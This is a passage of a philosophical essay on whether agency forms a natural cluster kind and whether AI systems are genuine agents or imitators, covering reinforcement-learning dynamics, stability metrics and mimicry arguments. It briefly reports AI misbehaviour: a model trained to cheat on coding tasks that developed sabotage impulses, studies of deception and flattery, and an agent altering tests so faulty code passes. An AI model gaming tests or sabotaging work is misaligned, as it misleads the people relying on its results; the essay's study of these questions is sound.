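There is some sign that traits vary together among larger models. PaperAgent's *What Drives AI Model Evolution?* summarizes an OpenAI study of 13 models, from o1 to GPT-5.5, which used 33 tests of traits such as deception and flattery and found a weak but significant positive relationship among these traits. The tests concern good behavior more than agency, and the models may share much of their training because they all come from one company. The newer models were also more capable and probably had better safety training, so it is hard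 to tell what made their traits vary together.

### Does reinforcement learning tie the properties together?

Even a strong correlation would not settle whether a shared cause binds the properties together. The most obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, because developers use it to turn language models into agents. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Agents now train in about a million environments.

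The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict which behaviors will spread during this training, using an idea from population genetics. The model attempts the same task several times. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Let π be the fraction of attempts that show some behavior, and let g be how much more reward attempts earn with the behavior than without it. Then L, which we can read as the log-odds of the behavior, grows at roughly

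dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training method. A behavior that helps can still spread slowly if it is rare. The factor π(1 − π) is about 0.01 when 1 percent of attempts show the behavior and 0.25 when half of them do, so with the same advantage the log-odds grow about 25 times as fast in the second case. A behavior that never appears can't spread at all.

Extending this to two behaviors shows when reinforcement learning would connect them. Suppose a task succeeds only if the model both plans ahead and checks its work, and the two behaviors occur independently. Planning then helps only in attempts that also include checking, so its advantage g equals the fraction of attempts with checking. If each behavior occurs in 10 percent of attempts, g · π(1 − π) is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. If each occurs in half of attempts, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, about 14 times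 as large. Each behavior makes the other more useful, which is one of the two ways Boyd thought a cluster could hold together.

If either behavior is enough for success, planning helps only in attempts without checking, so its advantage shrinks as checking becomes more common. When 90 percent of attempts include checking, g for planning is 0.1. Training on such tasks could produce a model that checks everything and rarely plans.

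Reinforcement learning can make the properties of agency occur together or favor some at the expense of others, depending on the tasks. Long tasks plausibly require several of the properties at once, because a single uncorrected mistake can ruin hours of work. If so, long tasks would be a good mechanism for keeping the properties together, but this remains theoretical until someone measures how the advantage of one property changes as another becomes more common.

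Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is mainly concerned with misaligned traits and is meant to replace arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. A cluster theorist could apply it to pairs of traits. Two traits might spread together because training rewards each of them separately or because one makes the other more useful, and only the second would mean that the traits are causally connected.

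Varied training might favor one general strategy that produces several properties. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is initially very rare. Intuitively, a trick for one game helps only in that game, while working out what would score well helps in all of them. To work this out, a model has to represent what its actions would lead to, which is close to the ability Davoody Beni considers the essence of agency. If varied training does favor this strategy, the million environments Lambert mentions could be producing a common cause of planning and control. Perhaps Olmo 3 showed no reward-seeking because its training was less varied, but nobody has tested that explanation.

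Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a single strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it trained a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies the model had already seen in its earlier training data. A model might therefore plan carefully when it writes software and hardly at all when it answers an email. In that case, the claim that the model plans would be a poor basis for predicting its behavior unless the claim also specified the task.

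### Shared text and copied designs

Language models also learn from text in which the properties of agency occur together. People in stories, biographies and forum posts who pursue a goal usually also plan, learn from mistakes and stop themselves from doing foolish things. A model that imitates such people could acquire several of these properties at once, even if developers reward only one.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains in a similar way why AI assistants seem so human. Developers train assistants to be warm and conversational, but this only partly explains it. When Anthropic trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also developed other bad tendencies, including impulses toward sabotage. On Anthropic's account, cheating suggested a malicious personality, so the model took on other traits of that personality too.

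Good traits seem to spread in the same way. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data about beneficial traits into a larger training program. The resulting model was more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of evaluations of deception, harmful advice and other problems. It improved even when all the added data came from a single domain and the evaluations seemed unrelated to it.

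These experiments are stronger evidence of a causal connection than the correlation across 13 models, because the researchers changed some traits and saw others change too. But these were traits of moral character. To test agency in the same way, researchers could train a model only to keep trying after it fails at coding, then check whether it also plans further ahead when it organizes a trip. A separate question is whether models would belong to the same kind as humans if they had copied the cluster from human text.

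Developers may also cause the properties to occur together by copying one another. In one training method, several specialist models teach a single final model. Lambert traces this method from MiMo-V2-Flash to DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models. Selection by customers adds to this effect. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer gives the next job to the AI instance that completed the last one, and that platforms cut off instances that break the rules. If customers want long jobs done with little supervision, developers whose systems can plan but not persist will lose business.

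*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training methods as a population whose members compete and get copied, like genes. Its mathematical model describes how selection changes the average strength of one trait. The model assumes that one measure of a method's success depends only on that trait, so it can't be used to predict whether two traits will spread together. That would require a model in which a method's success depended on a combination of traits.

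Copying also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If ten models share a training method and all ten both plan and persist, a researcher has something closer to one observation than to ten. Similarly, ten puppies from the same litter are weak evidence about whether brown fur and floppy ears go together in dogs generally.

Selection by customers also does little to favor self-maintenance. People pay for finished work, and most have no reason to want software that tries to keep itself running. So this mechanism might hold together goal-directedness, planning and control while leaving self-maintenance out of the cluster.

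In some settings, users might even want developers to separate properties that usually go together. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent that runs critical infrastructure should be very persistent but have little independence, while a research assistant could have more independence and hold its preferences loosely. They propose to control each dimension with an "agency slider." Researchers would look for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to, say, persistence, and then push the activity along that direction:

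h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's activity at some layer, v is the direction, and α is how strongly to push along it. Boddy and Joseph haven't shown that this works. If it does, it would also be a good test of the binding claim. If turning up persistence left planning and independence unchanged, the properties would be less closely connected than the cluster view suggests. If planning and independence rose too, we would need to explain why.

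### Reynolds's test for a cluster

Reynolds applies the theory of HPC kinds directly to AI, though to general intelligence rather than agency. He thinks intelligence consists of a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together under stress. Existing tests measure the abilities once and add up the scores, so they can't distinguish a system with lasting abilities from one whose performance collapses a day later or as soon as someone removes a tool.

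Reynolds starts from a set of tests by Hendrycks and colleagues that covers ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the areas equally, but Reynolds would give more weight to those most closely associated with general intelligence in humans, such as reasoning. He also proposes three measures of stability.

The first of them, the profile stability index, measures whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses. A tester gives the system all ten tests, then repeats them after each of several disturbances, such as a three-day delay or a smaller context window, and calculates the correlation between the old and new scores. Suppose three disturbances give correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Reynolds doesn't average them directly, because correlations aren't normally distributed. He first converts them with Fisher's transformation:

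arctanh(0.9) = 1.472, arctanh(0.8) = 1.099, arctanh(0.5) = 0.549

The average of these is 1.040. Converting it back gives an average correlation of tanh(1.040) = 0.778. The index is then

(1 + 0.778) / 2 = 0.89

Reynolds treats 0.85 or more as a sign of a robust profile, so this system would pass.

The lower part of the scale is misleading. If the new scores have no correlation with the old ones, the index is still (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Reynolds describes a score near 0.5 as halfway to random reorganization, but by his own formula random reorganization would produce that score. He calls a system "highly brittle" only if it scores below 0.3, which requires an average correlation below −0.4. The system's strengths would have to turn into weaknesses, so a system whose scores became pure noise would usually not be called highly brittle. Reporting the average correlation would avoid this problem.

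The index also doesn't reflect the overall level of performance. The correlation is perfect even if every score falls by half, so Reynolds wants testers to report the change in average performance as well.

His other two measures are durable learning and error correction. To test durable learning, an evaluator teaches the system new material, tests it immediately, and tests it again after one, three and seven days in new sessions without tools. If a system scores 0.8 just after the lesson and then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it has kept 75, 50 and 25 percent of what it learned, for an average of 0.5. To test error correction, the evaluator gives the system several attempts at a difficult task. The system scores well if its errors fall from the first attempt to the last without rising in between.

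Reynolds combines the scores for profile stability, error correction and durable learning by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so that a high score can't fully make up for a low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give about 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. All of his scores are illustrations, and he doesn't report results for any real AI system.

### What a test of agency would need

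The index measures whether one system's profile lasts, while the clustering claim is about whether systems with some of the properties of agency tend to have the others. Replacing the index's ten areas of intelligence with the five candidate properties of agency therefore wouldn't make it a test of clustering. A system that planned brilliantly but had no control over its behavior would get a perfect profile score as long as it stayed that way. Reynolds is aware of the difference, and chooses to assess individual systems and treat patterns across a population as background.

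To test the clustering claim, researchers would therefore have to compare many systems with different origins and calculate the correlations between properties across them. Before that, they could use Reynolds's index to exclude scores that aren't stable when the test is reworded or repeated a day later.

Five properties are also very few for calculating a correlation. Reynolds gives a formula for the uncertainty in the average transformed correlation:

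standard error = 1 / √((n − 3) × number of disturbances)

With ten areas and three disturbances, the standard error is 0.22, and a score of 0.89 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.77 to 0.95. With five properties, the standard error is 0.41, and the interval is about 0.62 to 0.98. Both intervals are probably too narrow because every retest is compared with the same original scores, as Reynolds points out. Testers could reduce the uncertainty by measuring each property in several ways.

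The weights would have to change too. Reynolds bases them partly on how abilities correlate in humans. Using those weights to study whether the properties of agency occur together in machines would assume part of the answer. It would be safer to start with equal weights.

"Agency as a Homeostatic Property Cluster Kind" proposes experiments that change one ability and measure the others, and these are the most useful part of its proposal. The paper predicts that improving durable learning will help models plan and keep using tools over time more than it helps them answer single factual questions. If better learning doesn't improve planning at all, it accepts that its account of the causal connection between learning and planning is wrong. The prediction concerns two of the candidate properties of agency, and developers could test it by adding a better memory to an existing model.

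### Model, tools or session?

Anyone conducting such a test has to decide whether "the AI system" means the trained model, the model together with its tools and stored notes, or one running session in which it works on a task. The same software can get very different scores depending on the choice.

| What to assess | Learning from outcomes | Goals | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | During training | Dispositions from training, but no task until someone supplies one | Produces text |
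| The model with tools and notes | Also between sessions, if it saves notes and uses them | Can keep a task across many sessions | Whatever the tools allow |
| One running session | Within the session | The current task | Whatever the tools allow, until the session ends |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a single underlying model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools. Dung's judgments depend on these too. He says that language models that only produce text lack efficacy, and that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone gives it a prompt. A company could change both by connecting the same model to a web browser and a timer.

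Reynolds assesses a single model instance and treats tools as supports that a tester should weaken or remove. He distinguishes supports that extend an ability from those that merely substitute for a missing one. In his example, two systems each score 80 percent on retrieving information. With weakened supports, the first scores 70 percent and the second 45. With no supports, they score 65 and 20. He concludes that much of the second system's original score came from its supports.

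That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is intelligent, but it is too strict for agency. Taking away an agent's stored notes may be like taking away a person's notebook if the agent uses them only occasionally, or more like damaging the hippocampus if the agent normally keeps what it learns there. If the agent reads the notes at the start of every session and updates them at the end, they are part of how it learns.

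The best system to study for the clustering claim is usually the model with its tools and notes. This is the system that people give tasks to and whose planning, memory and actions affect one another. Researchers would have to describe its setup exactly, since a new tool could change the result. They could still remove parts one at a time to find out which properties depend on which.

Researchers should use the same unit of analysis for every property, whichever unit they choose. Otherwise, they can easily mistake properties of different systems for a cluster. For example, they might credit a language model with learning because its training changed it, with planning because it planned during one session, and with lasting memory because a database kept its notes. If the model in that session had no access to the database, no single system had all three properties.

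## Are AI systems members of the kind or imitators of its signs?

If researchers found a single AI system that learned, planned and controlled its own behavior, they would still have to ask why it did so. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of signs that people plan and learn. A model might pick up those signs and little else.

### What makes something an imitator

Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes but can't sting. Birds learn from wasps to avoid striped insects, so the hoverflies that looked most like wasps tended to survive. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) analyzes such cases in terms of a model (the wasp), a mimic (the hoverfly) and a receiver (the bird). A wasp's stripes normally indicate a sting. The hoverfly has similar stripes because of how birds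 react to the resemblance. A cloud that looks like a dog isn't a mimic, because nobody's reaction to clouds explains its shape.

A mimic in this sense can have the property it signals. Some poisonous species mimic other poisonous species, since predators learn one pattern faster than two. Imitators are a narrower category, which show the outward signs of a kind because something copied or selected for those signs, but lack the mechanism that normally produces them. Showing that a language model is a mimic therefore doesn't show that it is an imitator.

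Four verdicts on an AI system are possible, and each has a parallel in the question of whether some striped insect is a wasp.

| Verdict | Insect parallel | What would be true of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A wasp of a species nobody has seen before | It has enough of the properties of agency, and a mechanism of the right type binds them |
| Borderline case | An extinct insect partway between wasps and the bees that evolved from them | No fact settles whether its properties and mechanism are enough |
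| Member of a different but overlapping kind | A bee, which can sting but feeds its young on pollen | It really has some of the properties, but a different mechanism binds them, perhaps together with properties that animals lack |
| Imitator | A hoverfly | It shows the signs because of copying or selection, and lacks the mechanism |

Some of the disagreement about whether AI systems are agents may come from ignorance about the systems rather than from their being borderline cases. Similarly, people may be unable to tell whether a blurry photograph shows a wasp or a hoverfly, even though the insect is one or the other.

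### Are a machine's goals its own?

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that AI systems can only mimic agency, because an agent has to set its own goals. Organisms can do this, on Jaeger's view, because they make and maintain themselves, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave them. People supply a program's instructions, data and target, so Jaeger concludes that it always acts on someone else's behalf. The program also has nothing at stake, since people can erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs.

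Jaeger adds that organisms live in a "large world," where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what their problems are. Programs, he says, operate in a small world, in which someone has defined every problem in advance. This contrast was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because people now give language model agents vague requests in ordinary language, and the agents have to work out what would count as finishing the job. Jaeger could reply that they only mimic this ability too, but then it is hard to see what a program could do to count against his view.

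In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009. They find that a language model fails the condition of individuality, because people build it and keep it running, and nothing it does sustains it. It fails the condition of normativity because its standards of success come from a training target that people chose. It partly meets the third condition, that an agent be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bare model only responds to prompts, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and added memory, planning steps and tools let it steer itself further. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals.

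Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are "interlocutor automata," machines that can hold up one side of a conversation. The models learned from texts in which people pursue purposes, so their output has the structure of purposeful activity, although on this view the models themselves have none. Barandiaran and Almendros reserve "action" for what agents do, "operation" for what machines do, and "task" for anything that either could carry out, such as writing a summary. Their position comes close to the view that language models belong to a different kind that overlaps with agents.

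Barandiaran and Almendros cite the models' failure to notice their mistakes unless someone asks as evidence that they have no norms of their own. Newer models trained to reason at length often do catch their own mistakes. Failing to notice a mistake is also weak evidence that something isn't an agent, because *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can't use and never finds out. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that swimming the wrong way is bad for the bacterium, which may starve, while nothing is bad for the model. Their argument would then depend on whether mistakes can be bad for a system, not on whether it can detect them.

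Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that when a machine appears to be an agent, it only reflects the agency of the people who made it. They also ask who would judge whether an AI system's action had succeeded, the system or its creator.

But a goal can come from someone else and still belong to whoever pursues it. Shepherds bred border collies to herd, yet a collie that rounds up sheep is pursuing a goal of its own. When a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites its program, it is judging its own work by a standard that people chose, much as an apprentice carpenter does.

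Jaeger, Barandiaran and Almendros, and Soto and Sonnenschein all rely on the fact that AI systems, unlike animals, don't maintain themselves. For a cluster theorist, self-maintenance is one missing property. Its absence would matter much more if it bound the other properties together, as the organizational account suggests, but the best evidence for this concerns bacteria pursuing particular chemicals, not animals making plans. These arguments therefore show that AI systems would be atypical agents. Showing that they are imitators also requires explaining how they could have acquired the signs of agency without the underlying mechanism.

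### Two arguments from the debate about consciousness

Schwitzgebel and Pober offer such an explanation for signs of consciousness. They begin with a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. When people say "hello," they usually intend to greet someone. The toy makes the same sound because its designers expected children to recognize it as a greeting, so the sound is no evidence that the toy intends anything. In general, they argue, a sign that results from mimicry doesn't by itself justify inferring the feature it normally indicates. Since language models mimic signs of consciousness, people can't infer from those signs that the models are conscious. The argument removes one reason for thinking that the models are conscious, but it doesn't show that they aren't.

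The claim that language models are mimics rests on how developers pre-train them. Pre-training strengthens whatever makes a model's output match human text, and only because it matches. If people had always written that the capital of California was Fresno, a pre-trained model would answer "Fresno," even if that were false. A child who learns a new word also copies adults, but Schwitzgebel and Pober don't count this as mimicry, because the child repeats the word after seeing the object and understanding that the word refers to it.

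Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore treat a system's history as evidence. If an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, it would be reasonable to assume that it was conscious. Otherwise humans would be strangely lucky to be conscious when equally sophisticated beings were not. It would not be reasonable to assume the same of a robot that engineers designed to mimic people, even if it behaved just as impressively. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue only that history affects what people can conclude about a system, and they take no position on whether it affects what the system *is*.

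Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a similar difficulty the gaming problem. As YFile (2023) presents it, gaming occurs when a system that isn't sentient draws on human-generated training data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people that it is. This doesn't require anyone to intend deception. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, which draws on Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, notes that any single sign of sentience can occur without sentience. Researchers who study animals can deal with this by looking for many different signs, as a doctor looks for several symptoms. But looking for more signs may not help with a model whose training data describe all of them.

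Both arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to agency. Nobody can directly observe whether a system is conscious, but goal-directedness is partly a matter of what a system does. If a system really behaves in a goal-directed way, it is hard to call its goal-directedness a false impression, however the system came to have it. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention John Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a storm won't leave anyone wet, but a program that simulates a navigator working out a route does work out a route. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't insist that AI systems lack complex goal-seeking, which they define purely by behavior.

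A written plan is only a sign of planning, because a model can write a sensible plan that has no effect on what it does next. Even when an AI system has several properties of agency, they may not support the same predictions that they support in animals. This second possibility is more serious for a cluster theorist, since a natural kind is supposed to make such predictions reliable.

### How imitators weaken a prediction

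The earlier numerical model had a mechanism that made four properties, A, B, C and D, good predictors of one another, but it had no imitators. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, and 300 have the mechanism. As before, each of these has any given property with probability 0.9, and each of the other 700 has it with probability 0.1. Developers then train 200 of the 700 to show A, B and C every time, but these 200 still have D with probability 0.1.

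| Group | Number of systems | Expected number that show A, B and C | Expected number that also have D |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mechanism | 300 | 300 × 0.9³ = 218.7 | 218.7 × 0.9 = 196.83 |
| Without it, trained to show the signs | 200 | 200 | 200 × 0.1 = 20 |
| Without it, untrained | 500 | 500 × 0.1³ = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Total | 1,000 | 419.2 | 216.88 |

Someone who observes A, B and C can therefore expect D with probability

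216.88 / 419.2 = 0.52

In the earlier model, which had no imitators, the probability was 0.90.

The three signs still help predict D, since 52 percent of the systems that have them also have D, compared with 34 percent of all the systems. But predicting D from them used to be right nine times out of ten and is now right only about half the time, even though the 300 systems with the mechanism have not changed.

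Knowing a system's history makes it much easier to tell whether it has D. About 90 percent of untrained systems with the three signs have D, compared with 10 percent of trained systems with those signs. This supports Schwitzgebel and Pober's view that it can be reasonable to draw different conclusions about two systems with the same outward signs.

The model also shows why a longer checklist may not help. Suppose there are ten signs instead of three, and the 200 imitators have learned to show them all. Only about 105 of the 300 systems with the mechanism would show all ten, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. About a third of the systems with a perfect score would then have the mechanism, compared with 52 percent in the three-sign version. Without the imitators, a perfect score on ten signs would be almost conclusive evidence of the mechanism.

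This calculation assumes that training never produces the mechanism. If half of the 200 trained systems acquired it while learning to show the signs, the expected number with D would be 100 instead of 20. The probability of D given the three signs would rise to 296.88 / 419.2, or 0.71. Researchers could check trained systems for D to estimate how many had acquired the mechanism. A rate of 10 percent would suggest that none had, and a rate of 50 percent would suggest that half had.

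### When training rewards results

Sometimes the easiest way to produce the sign of a property is to have the property. Schwitzgebel and Pober imagine that a butterfly could get a monarch's colors most easily by making a chemical that is toxic to predators, which would make the mimics toxic too. They also point out that the obvious way to act, over a long period, as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A mimic is more likely to need the real property when the receiver is harder to satisfy, and an employer who checks a month's work is much harder to satisfy than a bird that glimpses some stripes. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) likewise allows that the mechanisms underlying an AI agent's mimicry could turn out to be functionally equivalent to those underlying human behavior.

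Developers also train models in ways that don't reward resemblance. An agent that learns to fix software may earn its reward only when the program runs, whether or not its method looks human. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that if you follow someone's route across stepping stones to keep your feet dry, you are imitating that person but not mimicking them, because no observer's reaction explains your route. The software agent is in a similar position. Suppose a new version of a programming language drops an old command. A model trained only on older text would keep using the command, but a model that started from the same text and was then trained by running its programs would learn to stop.

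In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong suggests that reinforcement learning may give a system goals of its own in some sense. Following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, Wong notes that this training makes a system's outputs sensitive to how useful they are for obtaining reward. The resulting goal may not be the one the developers intended. An agent that learns to alter the tests so that its faulty program passes does have a goal, which is to pass the tests, and it isn't copying a conscientious programmer.

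But the reward has to depend on results. If human raters reward answers that sound thoughtful, a model may learn only to sound thoughtful. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that rewarding a model for correct answers or successful action makes it less of a pure mimic, whereas rewarding humanlike answers does the opposite. They still think pre-training is the main reason a language model's output resembles human text. They say the argument will no longer apply if developers someday train models mainly through direct engagement with the world.

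Much of the behavior that results-based training strengthens first came from human text, but that origin doesn't make it imitation. Alex, a parrot studied by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, used the abilities behind parrots' mimicry to say "four corner paper," but he said it when square pieces of paper were present. Schwitzgebel and Pober count this as a true signal. Copying explains how Alex could make the sounds, but he made them at that moment because the paper was there. Similarly, copying can explain how a model first came to make plans, but it still makes them because they succeed.

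A chess program that learns entirely by playing against itself has no human player to copy. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say their argument doesn't apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry. They add that mimics that began to evolve independently of what they mimic would be "an intermediate case." That seems to describe a language model agent after long training on results.

### Is "agent" like "mammal" or like "eye"?

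Even if training on results causes planning, learning and control to occur together in some AI systems, the mechanism would differ from those in animals. A cluster theorist would have to decide whether that difference puts the systems in a different kind.

Boyd allows a kind to have several mechanisms and to change over time, as a historical process does. This part of his definition clearly covers wolves that change over thousands of years, because the later wolves descend from the earlier ones. It less clearly covers a mechanism that starts independently somewhere else. Boyd's comparison allows for both a particular process that happened once, such as the First World War, and a type of process that recurs, such as erosion. So this part of the definition doesn't settle whether agency could arise a second time in machines.

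Biologists face a similar question about convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Their answer depends on the category. Pigeons are warm-blooded and feed their chicks a kind of milk made in their crops, but they aren't mammals, because "mammal" refers to one branch of the family tree. Descent matters here because it supports predictions. If an animal is a mammal, we can predict that it has three small bones in each middle ear, because living mammals inherited these bones along with milk. Pigeon milk evolved separately, so it doesn't support the same prediction, and pigeons have only one such bone in each ear.

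"Eye" works differently, because octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, from ancestors that had at most very simple light-sensitive organs. In each, a lens focuses light onto a layer of light-sensitive cells, which is one of the few ways to form a sharp image. If we know that an animal has an eye of this type, we can predict that clouding the lens will blur its vision, but not whether the eye has a blind spot. Humans have a blind spot because their nerve fibers run across the front of the retina and have to pass through it, while octopuses have none because their fibers leave from the back. The category supports predictions that follow from what eyes do, but few that follow from how one lineage built them.

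A glass eye looks much more like a human eye than an octopus's eye does, but it detects no light. If agents are a kind in the way eyes are, outward resemblance to humans is a poor guide to whether something is an agent, and so is descent.

Soto and Sonnenschein come closest to defining agency by descent, the way "mammal" is defined. They list historicity as a characteristic of living agents, meaning that every organism comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can appear spontaneously. But this requirement is weaker than shared descent, because aliens with a separate family tree would meet it. The first organisms would not meet it, yet if one of them maintained itself and moved toward food, its lack of a parent seems a strange reason to deny that it was an agent.

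Wong points out that artificial systems let philosophers separate what agency is from how it evolved. The comparison with eyes is better if people mainly want to use the category "agent" to predict what a system will do, such as whether it will look for another route when something blocks the first. If they want to predict whether it gets hungry or fears death, descent matters much more, and "animal" would be a better category.

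The laws of optics explain why lenses and retinas go together. A cluster theorist who compares agency with eyes needs an equally specific explanation of why planning, learning and control go together. One possible explanation is that long tasks plausibly require all three at once. Evolution and training might then be two ways of meeting the same requirements. But long tasks don't require a system to maintain itself, so a kind based on them might not include self-maintenance.

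Octopus eyes are good evidence that lenses and retinas go together for a reason, because they evolved separately from ours. A self-taught chess program could provide similar evidence about the properties of agency. Language models are weaker evidence that agents are a natural kind because they copy from human writing, but this copying doesn't exclude them from the kind.

### Evidence that would separate the verdicts

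Wong distinguishes behavioral and architectural approaches to deciding whether a system is an agent. In the first, researchers observe the system as a field biologist would observe a new species, and in the second, they study its internal organization as a physiologist would. People who rely on behavioral evidence alone see too many agents, as with Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles, while relying on architectural evidence alone can lead them to reject any system that isn't built like the agents they already know.

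Wong concludes that researchers need evidence about both a system's behavior and its internal workings. If they found nothing inside a system that could plausibly support agency, they would stop calling it an agent however well it behaved. The cluster view gives them some guidance, which is to look for whatever connects the properties without assuming that it must be a nervous system or a metabolism.

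Conversation is especially weak behavioral evidence of agency. Wong reports a 2024 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real humans to be human 67 percent of the time. Pre-training rewards a model for matching human text, so we would expect it to converse like a human whether or not it is an agent. The table lists four better sources of evidence.

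| Evidence | If the system is a member | If it belongs to a different but overlapping kind | If it is an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior under disturbance | It recovers, even from unfamiliar disturbances | It recovers from some types and regularly fails at others | It recovers only when its training covered something similar |
| Properties absent from the training data | Many of those expected of agents appear | Some appear, along with others that animals lack | They appear no more often than in systems without the mechanism |
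| Internal mechanisms | The properties depend on one another or on a common cause, much as in animals | They are connected, but differently | Each sign has a separate source |
| Generalizations from animals | Most of those about agency hold | Those about the shared properties hold | They fail for anything beyond the copied signs |

**Behavior under disturbance.** A hoverfly's disguise stops working when a bird seizes it, because the fly can't sting. Testers can put an AI agent in a similar position by blocking its usual way of doing a task. If it writes that it will try a different approach and then repeats the command that just failed, it has produced a sign of control without exercising control. The disturbance has to be new to the system, since a model could have learned from text how people deal with familiar ones. Testers could invent a tool with unusual rules and then change them halfway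 through the task.

**Properties absent from the training data** correspond to D in the numerical model. They are hard to find for language models, because people have written about nearly everything that agents do. Researchers could remove one deliberately, for example by training a model on text without any descriptions of people giving up on hopeless tasks. They could then reward it for results on other tasks and see whether it learned to give up when it should. They could also study systems that never learned from human text, such as programs that teach themselves to play games. If learning, planning and control went together in many such systems, copying people couldn't be the reason.

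Researchers could test whether a model's written plan guides its actions by editing the plan before the model acts on it. If the model does what it would have done anyway, the written plan wasn't guiding it. The model might still be planning in some other way, so researchers would also need to look for internal activity that represents possible outcomes, change it, and check whether the model's choices change.

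Wong suggests another test, which is whether a system's general abilities depend on more specific ones, as they do in humans and other animals. A system that does well in open conversation but badly at simple abstract puzzles may not work in the same way. ChatGPT did badly at such puzzles when Wong was writing. Newer models do much better, so that evidence is out of date, but researchers can still use the method to check whether an agent's general planning skill breaks down into more specific skills.

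**Generalizations from animals.** Like the rats that pressed a lever for food, OpenAI's o3 changed what it did when it got new information about an outcome. But long training made o3 more sensitive to such information, while it tends to make rats less sensitive. The generalization that held concerns what an agent has to do to pursue a goal, and the one that failed may depend on how animal brains happen to store habits. Octopus eyes may be a similar case, since they form images as vertebrate eyes do but have no blind spot. Two generalizations are far too few to settle whether AI systems are members of the kind.

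A borderline case would give mixed results however much researchers learned. The results so far are mixed partly because researchers have run few of these tests, and partly because "AI system" covers such different things. A language model with only pre-training is the most likely imitator, since its training rewarded only resemblance to human text. A self-taught chess program isn't imitating anyone, but it plans in such a narrow domain that it may belong to a different kind. Language model agents trained on the results of long tasks have the strongest claim to membership. They are also the hardest to judge, because they have learned both from human text and from their own successes and failures.
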